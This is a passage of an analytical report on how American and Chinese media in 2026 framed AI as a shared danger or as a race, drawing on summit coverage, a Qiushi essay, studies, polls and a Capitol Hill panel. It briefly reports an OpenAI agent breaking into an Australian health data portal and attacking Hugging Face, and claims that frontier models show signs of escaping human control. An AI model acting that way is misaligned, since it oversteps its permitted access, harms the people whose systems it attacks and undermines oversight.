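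CCTV's feature, which a local news site in Shandong posted on October 5, went much further. It covered an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government health data portal in June and the attack on Hugging Face in July. It quoted a former Anthropic researcher's warning of human extinction and showed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio telling the UN Security Council about a threat that no member could contain alone. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in physics for work behind modern AI, said in the program that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over.

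The feature, broadcast in Chinese on state television, presents the shared-risk frame in full. But every AI failure it includes is American. The narration also says that Washington's light regulation is meant to preserve American technological hegemony, and that refusing to work with China is a core method of keeping a monopoly. It mocks a voluntary safety agreement that Trump and six American AI companies signed on September 29, noting that the document misspelled "United". The feature then returns to the common interest and says the two countries should cooperate, though it concedes that they will go on competing.

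CCTV had more than a week to prepare a long feature, while the AP was writing on the day. CCTV also took much of its material from the Western press, including CNN, The Guardian and a Time cover story on AI reaching a tipping point. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that only Chinese journalists explained the danger.

### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during a summit of Pacific Rim economies. This time the accounts of what they had agreed about AI differed.

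- **Trump's account:** He said that the two leaders agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column "The AI arms race has a new front".
- **A stronger version:** BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from a news aggregator, said that they had agreed to establish guardrails, not merely that some were needed.
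- **China's account:** In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump"), Xi says the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention guardrails.
- **A disagreement:** Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the leaders had set out contrasting approaches, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

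These versions are partly compatible, since Trump could reject global regulation and still want a few rules between the two countries. But saying that guardrails are needed is much weaker than agreeing to build them, and the report of an agreement comes from an aggregator that may only have paraphrased Trump's remark. The safest conclusion is that the two men discussed the subject and that neither government published any guardrails.

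The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC about another agreement, this one on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes two versions of it from the interview. The first is that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. An automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles would violate the first version but probably not the second.

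Voice of America reported in November that the agreement on military AI did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Writing for the technology site TechRadar, Udinmwen (2026) stated the agreement as fact in the headline, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, but pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work. The claim is believable because Xi accepted a narrower principle about nuclear weapons in 2024, but Reuters was right to attribute it to Bessent by adding "Bessent says" to its headline.

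Reuters also mentioned the AI race in its first sentence, which says that the leaders agreed "even as the two countries compete for AI supremacy". Bessent gave it good reason to, since he described both a shared danger and a Chinese threat in the same interview. He insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, but also said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

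Xinhua's report does not mention who is ahead in AI or the chip restrictions that the US Commerce Department had tightened three days earlier. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported in The Straits Times that the chip dispute remained unresolved. Xinhua attributes the warning about AI risk to Xi, at the end of a long paragraph that also covers Taiwan, drugs and telephone fraud. It reports that Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Chinese readers could easily infer that Xi was worried about AI and Trump wanted to do business in it.

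Some foreign headlines drew the same contrast. In September, *‘Under human control’* (2026), in Singapore's The Business Times, had already presented Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs. Xi's words support that headline, but calling for human control commits a government to little if it doesn't say which systems it would restrict or who could check compliance.

The table compares the main reports from September to November.

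| Report | What leads | Who gets credit | Specific danger named | Turns to who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP, on ABC News | The safety channel | Both governments | None | No |
| Berkowitz, Axios | The dialogue | The White House and Bessent | None | Yes |
| Xinhua flash, in English | The dialogue | Both leaders | None | No |
| Caixin, in Chinese | The incident channel | Both leaders | None | No |
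| CCTV feature, in Chinese | The incident channel | Both leaders, with praise for Xi's ideas | Hacking by AI agents, military error, extinction | Yes, as an American obsession |
| Reuters, on AsiaOne | Humans in military decisions | Trump and Xi, on Bessent's word | Military AI acting alone, Chinese models in cyberattacks | Yes |
| Xinhua, in Chinese | The leaders' meeting | Xi, for raising AI safety | Loss of human control, in general terms | No |

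Four of the seven reports leave out the race, including the AP's, which many American outlets could run. But most of them use the cooperation frame rather than the shared-risk frame. They report that the two governments will talk about AI incidents but don't describe one, so a reader could be pleased about the diplomacy without learning more about the danger.

### The Qiushi essay

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), an essay under the name Qing Yuan. On November 27, Qiushi's website posted the essay as three shorter articles, all within half a minute. The best known is *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?").

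The essay starts with familiar dangers, including fake recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems in 2026, and military AI that leaves commanders less time to think, so that an error could quickly escalate a conflict. It then says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves, systems might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The essay stresses that such risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone.

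That article attributes the risks to how the technology develops and blames no country for them, though it complains that a few rich countries hold most of the world's large models and investment.

The second article, *全球人工智能治理体系存在哪些短板* (2026) ("What Are the Weak Points of the Global AI Governance System?"), accuses "certain countries" of treating too much of AI as a security matter, repeatedly imposing export controls, and forming closed clubs outside the United Nations. It says these actions have destroyed trust and made it hard to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. It doesn't name the United States, but most Chinese readers would know which country was meant. It also criticizes slow negotiations, overlapping institutions and weak enforcement, for which the United States is not solely responsible.

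The first article describes a shared risk and blames no one, while the original essay combines that story with the blockade story. The two stories are compatible, since export controls could make a real danger harder to manage. Combining them also serves Beijing's interests, because it makes the danger another reason to lift the controls.

The proposed remedies are modest for a threat to human survival. The third article, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System"), calls for safety red lines, early-warning systems and permanent human control, but it recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on those subjects might build trust, which is also the aim of Xiao's small steps, but Xiao's steps at least deal directly with AI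 failures.

Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said the essay's language on existential risk was the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence" reported his comment in November. His point is more about the publisher than the wording. Huxiu had opened an article with human extinction in September, but it is a commercial site, and Liu Shengyu's viral post was one engineer's opinion. Qiushi speaks for the party, so officials and editors elsewhere can repeat its wording with little fear of trouble.

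The warning about survival takes up only one sentence in a long essay, which gives a whole paragraph to the gap between rich and poor countries and commits the government to nothing. But Xi's remarks in Shenzhen three days later used the same phrase about keeping AI under human control, which suggests that the essay reflected official thinking.

American discussion of the essay seems to have stayed mostly among specialists. LessWrong is a web forum whose members worried about AI's threat to human survival long before most newspapers covered the subject.

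## Whether race coverage displaces coverage of shared danger

Several reports on the 2026 meetings left out the AI race and still told readers almost nothing about the danger. A shortage of stories about shared danger is therefore not enough to show that race stories are to blame. Critics who say that race coverage displaces those stories could mean any of three things:

- **Space:** Editors publish race stories instead of shared-risk stories, so readers see fewer warnings about a danger to both countries.
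- **Meaning:** Safety proposals still appear in the news, but people understand them as moves against the other country.
- **Influence:** Race stories make readers and lawmakers less willing to support safety rules or cooperation.

Race coverage might change how much space shared danger gets, what it is taken to mean, or how much the coverage influences readers, and any of these can happen without the others. A newspaper might double its coverage of AI's dangers but ask in every article whether safety rules would help China. The danger would get more space, but readers might come to see safety mainly as a question about China. Researchers can study space by counting articles and meaning by reading them closely, but they need experiments on people to measure influence.

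### Counting lost space

A frame can lose ground by one measure while gaining by another. The figures below are invented, and each story has only one frame.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Race stories | 200 (20%) | 1,600 (40%) |
| Shared-risk stories | 100 (10%) | 200 (5%) |
| Other AI stories | 700 (70%) | 2,200 (55%) |
| **All AI stories** | **1,000** | **4,000** |

The share of AI stories about shared risk halves, even though the number of them doubles. Someone who reads ten AI stories a week would see one about shared risk every two weeks instead of every week, while a congressional aide who searched for such stories would find twice as many.

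The fall in shared-risk stories' share of coverage doesn't prove that race stories displaced them. Excluding race stories, their share still fell from 12.5% to 8.3%, because stories about other subjects, such as new products, also grew faster than shared-risk stories. An editor who dropped a race story might also have replaced it with one about share prices rather than shared risk.

No published study seems to have tracked stories about shared risk in both countries over time, so there is no direct evidence that race coverage displaces them. CSET's Killer Robots frame declined relative to coverage of competition, but that frame was partly about weapons, so it doesn't measure shared risk alone. Xie and Jiang counted stories about cooperation but not about shared risk.

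In September 2026, attention to the race and to the danger seems to have grown together, at least in Washington. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported for Axios that worry about AI was disrupting the usual political alliances, bringing together Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump supporter. A day earlier, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the meeting between Trump and Xi. Two articles can't establish a trend, but they show that the same event, such as Amodei's essay, can produce stories about both the danger and the race.

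### Caution in North American news

*The Many Morals of AI*, an October 2026 study by Piper and Pearman, found extra caution in North American news about AI, but this does not necessarily mean that danger gets plenty of space. The study covers 12 news outlets from January 2022 to September 2024. It compares 8,924 articles that are mainly about AI with 4,000 that came up in the search but are about something else.

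The North American outlets are the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Canada's Globe and Mail. The only outlets from China, China Daily and the South China Morning Post, publish in English, so the study can't show what Chinese-language outlets reported.

Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to reduce each article's moral to a few keywords. They counted 13 keywords as signs of caution, including "risk", "safety", "privacy" and "fairness", and 10 as signs of innovation, including "progress" and "growth". People who checked the keywords for 100 articles judged 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. The two models agreed only modestly on which keywords were most common.

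North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to have a cautionary moral. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative the articles were, the gap shrank to 5.0 points.

| Share of negative articles | North America | Other regions |
|---|---|---|
| About AI | 33.1% | 12.8–14.7% |
| Comparison group | 40.8% | 14.9–24.5% |

The North American articles about AI were less negative than the North American comparison articles. Piper and Pearman base their conclusion about general negativity on these figures.

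However, the adjustment probably removes some of the concern about AI that it was supposed to isolate. The prompts in the study's appendix ask how a story represents AI, not how gloomy the story is overall, and an article that warns about AI will usually represent it negatively. That question is also odd for comparison articles that barely mention AI. North American news may well be gloomier in general, but these figures are weaker evidence of that than they appear to be.

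Whatever explains it, caution is not the same as shared risk. All of these invented stories could have a cautionary moral:

- A hospital's software gives worse advice to Black patients (fairness).
- A Chinese chatbot sends users' messages to Beijing (privacy).
- A senator says that America must stay ahead of China in AI to be safe (security).
- Scientists warn that no country could control a rogue AI (risk).

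Only the last story uses the shared-risk frame. The chatbot story uses the threat frame, and the senator's warning uses the race frame. None of the 13 caution keywords indicates who is in danger or who is to blame, so a rise in hostile stories about China could be counted as a rise in caution.

### How to detect displacement

*The Many Morals of AI* includes comparison articles that show what the news looks like when AI is not the subject. These suggest a way to test whether race coverage takes space from coverage of shared danger. A better study would combine a baseline like this with an analysis of sudden events.

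A researcher testing for displacement would need a moment when race coverage jumped for reasons unrelated to AI's dangers. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 would be a poor choice, because an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face at around the same time, which gave journalists a separate reason to write about danger. The release of DeepSeek's R1 is a better choice, although it fell on the day of Trump's inauguration, so political news was also taking up coverage.

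The study could work like this:

1. Collect every AI story from a set of American and Chinese outlets for several weeks before and after the event, and count those with the shared-risk frame.
2. Do the same for outlets in a country with less at stake in the contest, such as Canada.
3. Subtract the change in the Canadian outlets from the change in the others.
4. Repeat this for many events, since any single week can be unusual.

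Suppose shared-risk stories fell from 40 a week to 30 in American papers and from 20 to 18 in Canadian ones. The Canadian papers lost 10%, so the American papers might have dropped to 36 without extra race coverage. Extra race coverage would then account for about six of the ten stories lost each week. The true number might be higher, because Canadian papers also write about the race and print many of the same wire stories.

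The researcher should also count stories unrelated to AI, because race stories might mostly replace articles about elections or schools without reducing the number of warnings about AI. For China, the study would need to check for changes in official guidance, which could alter coverage in many outlets on the same day.

A second test would compare coverage of AI accidents in weeks when a major Chinese model comes out with coverage of accidents in quieter weeks. If race stories take space from shared-risk stories, accidents should get less coverage in the release weeks. Accidents differ in seriousness, so this test would need a large number of them. Nobody seems to have published either kind of study on AI.

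### The slowdown debate in Global Times

There is better evidence that rivalry changes how people interpret safety proposals. Within days of Amodei's September 12 essay, prominent Americans were publicly arguing about whether to slow AI down. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China.

In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report for Global Times, Qi (2026) presented the two sides of this argument as not truly opposed. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told the newspaper that American officials wanted to preserve their country's hegemony and that companies were using talk of a slowdown to pressure China. Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, said that warnings of runaway AI were "a packaged narrative for capital".

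Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls, so it was reasonable to say that his plan would contain China. But the experts explained Johnson's position the same way, even though he opposed slowing down. An explanation that fits both positions doesn't help a reader understand either one, and it makes the question of whether AI is dangerous seem irrelevant.

Ma's better objection was that every company wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Four days after the essay, there was little evidence against this. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation published on September 18, noted that the companies were still adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares. An American skeptic could make the same argument without mentioning China.

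The Global Times did not deny that AI was dangerous, and its investigation accepted that there were "legitimate safety concerns". Chen Qingrui (2026) had argued on September 14, in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that declaring a winner would not make the shared risks any less real. Chen used this shared-risk frame mainly to criticize Washington. Global Times readers could learn that AI endangers everyone and still conclude that American proposals to make it safer were tricks.

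Li Yuhua's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026) ("Behind America's Hidden War over an AI Slowdown, Another 'Hongmen Banquet' for China") describes the invitation to slow down AI together with America as a trap. The business site Huxiu republished the commentary from a WeChat account. Its title refers to a feast in 206 BC at which the host's side planned to kill a guest. In Li's account, if China refuses the invitation, America can accuse it of shirking its responsibility for AI safety. If China accepts, the agreement may rely on model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, and American standards could become the international template and limit China's ability to catch up.

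Li's worry about who writes the standards is fair. But two rivals could hardly agree to slow down without some way to check on each other. If Chinese readers come to see verification itself as containment, they will have a reason to oppose even an agreement that treats both countries equally.

### Bernie Sanders's panel with Chinese scientists

On April 29, 2026, Sanders hosted a panel at the US Capitol on whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). The other panelists included Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal.

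In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, the speakers plainly describe AI as a shared risk. Zeng says that nobody yet has a practical way to keep superintelligence from causing a catastrophe, and Xue says that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Xue calls the story of a race between America and China inaccurate but accepts that the two countries are rivals, and he proposes "safe zones" where they could still work together.

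Critics attacked the panel before it began. Fox News reported that Sanders was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, said that Sanders wanted to give China a say in how America handles AI. *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, an article by Stoll in the conservative Daily Wire, quoted Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, who said that China was "desperate to use the left" to set America back. According to Pekingnology, a Washington Post editorial after the event called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

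Some facts supported the critics. Xue chairs an AI governance committee backed by China's science ministry, and Fox linked Zeng to the same committee. Neither could easily criticize Beijing in public. Sanders had also introduced a bill to halt construction of new American data centers, which would slow only the United States.

But the bill and the panel raise different questions. It makes sense to argue that a halt to American construction would help China, whether or not the halt is a good idea. It is harder to see how a public conversation about safety standards would help China, since the panel gave it no chips and put no limits on American labs. A critic could say that the panel made Beijing's approach to governing AI look more respectable, but that is a much smaller harm. By putting the two together, Fox made the conversation look like part of a plan to slow America down.

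Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, was more careful. He told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns and that Americans should ask about child safety, effects on communities and lost jobs, but not in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party. America could handle all three of those problems alone. His list does not include losing control of AI, which is the danger that brought the panel together and the hardest one for a single country to deal with.

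Other critics used the language of safety to warn about other countries leading in AI rather than about the technology itself. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was any country other than the United States setting the global standard. Marc Andreessen, who also criticized the panel, had made a similar claim in an earlier essay, quoted by Transformer, that called Chinese domination "the single greatest risk of AI". A keyword search for "AI safety" or "risk" would count both statements as coverage of AI's dangers.

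| | The slowdown debate | The Sanders panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposal** | American labs slow down so that safety work can keep up | American and Chinese scientists work together on safety |
| **Critics' reading** | A way to contain China | A way to help Beijing |
| **Facts behind that reading** | Amodei wanted tighter chip controls | The Chinese guests had government ties, and Sanders wanted to halt American data centers |
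| **Question it avoids** | Would slowing down make AI safer? | Would shared standards make AI safer? |

The two readings mirror each other more closely than most of the coverage does, because each side's critics treat a safety proposal as a weapon for the other side. The criticism of Amodei is fairer, though, because he wrote that he wanted to slow China's progress, while nobody on Sanders's panel proposed anything aimed at the United States.

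American coverage was also more varied. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) presented the panel as a break with a race frame that "dominates both parties". Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) included Sanders' reply to his critics that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American and Chinese scientists could meet too. Tsinghua University's own account, I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), described a joint warning about a shared challenge, in a tone very different from that of Global Times in September.

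The two cases show that people in both countries sometimes treat safety proposals as moves in a contest, but they do not show that news coverage is the cause. Harrigan and Bessent had their own reasons to distrust Beijing. Researchers could test the effect of coverage by showing people the same safety proposal after either a story about the AI race or an unrelated one, and varying whether the proposal's supporters are American, Chinese or both. No such experiment seems to have been published.

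### What experiments and polls say about influence

The closest thing to a direct test of influence is an experiment in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from GovAI, an AI governance research group then part of Oxford University, describes the experiment.

Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe then randomly assigned people to read one of three messages or no further message:

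- **Stay ahead:** America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
- **Risks of a race:** An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity:** The same warning about war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

All of them then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

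The messages had little effect, except that the warning with Musk's quotation reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. GovAI doesn't explain what this is a percentage of, so the size of the effect is unclear. The race message did not noticeably reduce support for cooperation, which counts against the claim about influence.

This result is weak evidence, however, because the people who got no further message had already read about an arms race. The experiment therefore compares one race message with a slightly stronger one, and can't show what people would have thought without either. A single short text is also a poor substitute for years of headlines. The two warnings were about war between the countries, not AI escaping human control. With three messages and two statements, the experiment also had six chances to find an effect. Hawking's quotation came with the same warning about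 war as Musk's but had no clear effect, so the result may be partly due to chance or to the speaker.

Respondents did not see cooperation with China and more military AI as opposites. Their support for one was almost unrelated to their support for the other (a correlation of −0.05). People who think this way can read race stories without turning against cooperation.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared race messages with shared-risk messages. Related research is thin. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reviewed 251 studies and found that only 12.4%, or about 31, used survey experiments, and that the research hardly covered artificial general intelligence. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ran an experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China, but it varied the features of possible AI rules rather than news messages. People who saw AI as a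 high risk were more likely to support regulation. That fits the idea that coverage of danger matters, but people who already want regulation may also be more inclined to see risks.

Polls show what Americans say when someone asks them to choose.

| Poll | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Most preferred stricter AI rules even if American companies became less competitive, and most also wanted to slow China's AI |
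| Human Artistry Campaign, March 2026 | Americans | Guardrails for AI were more popular than leading China in technology |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Only 22% said it was not too important or not at all important for America to lead the world in AI |

Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that the two Change Research polls found majorities on these questions, but it doesn't give their size. Jones (2026) covered the March 2026 poll for Semafor in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. The coalition of artists' groups that paid for that poll wants limits on AI, so the poll's wording deserves extra scrutiny. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about leadership without making people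 choose between it and safety.

The polls suggest that many Americans want to lead in AI and also want to control it. The April 2026 question included the race argument, and most voters still chose stricter rules. So the argument doesn't outweigh other concerns, at least when a pollster states both sides. But every respondent heard the argument, so the poll can't show how many more would have favored strict rules if it hadn't mentioned China. The questions were also about domestic rules, which voters could want because of lost jobs or stolen data rather than any danger to humanity.

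There is even less evidence about lawmakers. Many cite China when they oppose limits on AI. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called Sanders's data center bill "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge, according to Fox News. But no experiment seems to have tested whether race coverage changed any lawmaker's mind, and a politician who already opposes a rule can easily adopt the China argument afterward.

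### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes the most detailed argument that the race story weakens safety policy. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up oversight of AI to win the race. He finds this belief in the statements of officials and companies. Vice President JD Vance warned a 2025 summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off, and OpenAI warned Washington of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

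Abiri doesn't argue over whether there is a race. He asks whether giving up regulation would make a country safer if there were one, and he rejects three promises behind the idea:

- **A lasting lead:** AI abilities spread too quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
- **Faster innovation:** Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD.
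- **Better security:** Without oversight, AI will first help propagandists and hackers, then people who want biological weapons. In the long run, countries will deploy systems that nobody can control.

The title adapts "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War idea that neither superpower could survive a nuclear war. In Abiri's version, each country drops its safeguards to get ahead of the other, and both end up less safe.

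The point about spreading abilities is strong, but it also weakens Abiri's case. If Chinese labs can match American models within months, strict American rules won't keep dangerous abilities from spreading for long either. The best answer is rules that both countries follow, and Abiri thinks the race has reduced international agreements to "toothless declarations of principle". A short lead could also help, for example by giving companies time to repair their software before attackers had equally good tools. The car example is the weakest part, because government subsidies and cheaper batteries also helped those companies.

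Abiri's article shows that powerful people use the race with China to argue against regulation, but it doesn't show how often the argument works. Companies have wanted lighter rules in many industries where there was no such race, and Congress rejected the ban on state AI laws despite warnings about losing the race. The article is also about political argument rather than journalism, so it can't show how much news coverage contributes to the argument's influence.

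At the Sanders panel, Xue Lan said three things hold back international action on AI: people are very uncertain about the risks, the technology changes faster than governments can respond, and rivalry keeps the main AI countries apart. If he is right, less race coverage would help only with the third.

### Rivalry as a reason to take danger seriously

Rivalry can also draw attention to danger. The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union led them to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons, because each feared what the other might do. Their strategic arms talks produced agreements in 1972, when both countries still had thousands of warheads. According to Li Yuhua, Amodei used these talks as a model for limiting the speed of AI development, though Li saw the comparison as part of the trap.

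The same thing may have happened on a small scale with the Sanders panel. Fox News and the Daily Wire attacked it for its Chinese guests, but both also told their readers something about the danger. Fox quoted Tegmark's description of the event as being about "AI existential risk". Stoll quoted Sanders's warning that people could lose control of AI and that it could turn against them. Both outlets might have ignored a panel of four American professors.

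Sanders tried to use the rivals' summit to draw attention to safety. Responsible Statecraft reported that he was "surprised and delighted" to see AI safety on the agenda for Trump's trip to Beijing. In a May 11 statement from his Senate office, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he urged the two leaders to let top scientists share technical information and agree on red lines for dangerous AI behavior. The later agreement on a channel for AI incidents and the warning in Qiushi also came from governments that were openly competing.

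The Cold War comparison has limits. Rendall and colleagues point out that the superpowers took decades to develop procedures for managing nuclear risk, and that nothing similar exists for AI more advanced than people. The source of the danger also differs. Americans who feared Soviet missiles already feared the weapons a treaty would limit, so fear of the rival led fairly directly to interest in arms control. An AI that escapes human control could come from a lab in California as easily as one in Beijing, but Americans who fear only Chinese AI might respond by asking their own labs to go faster.
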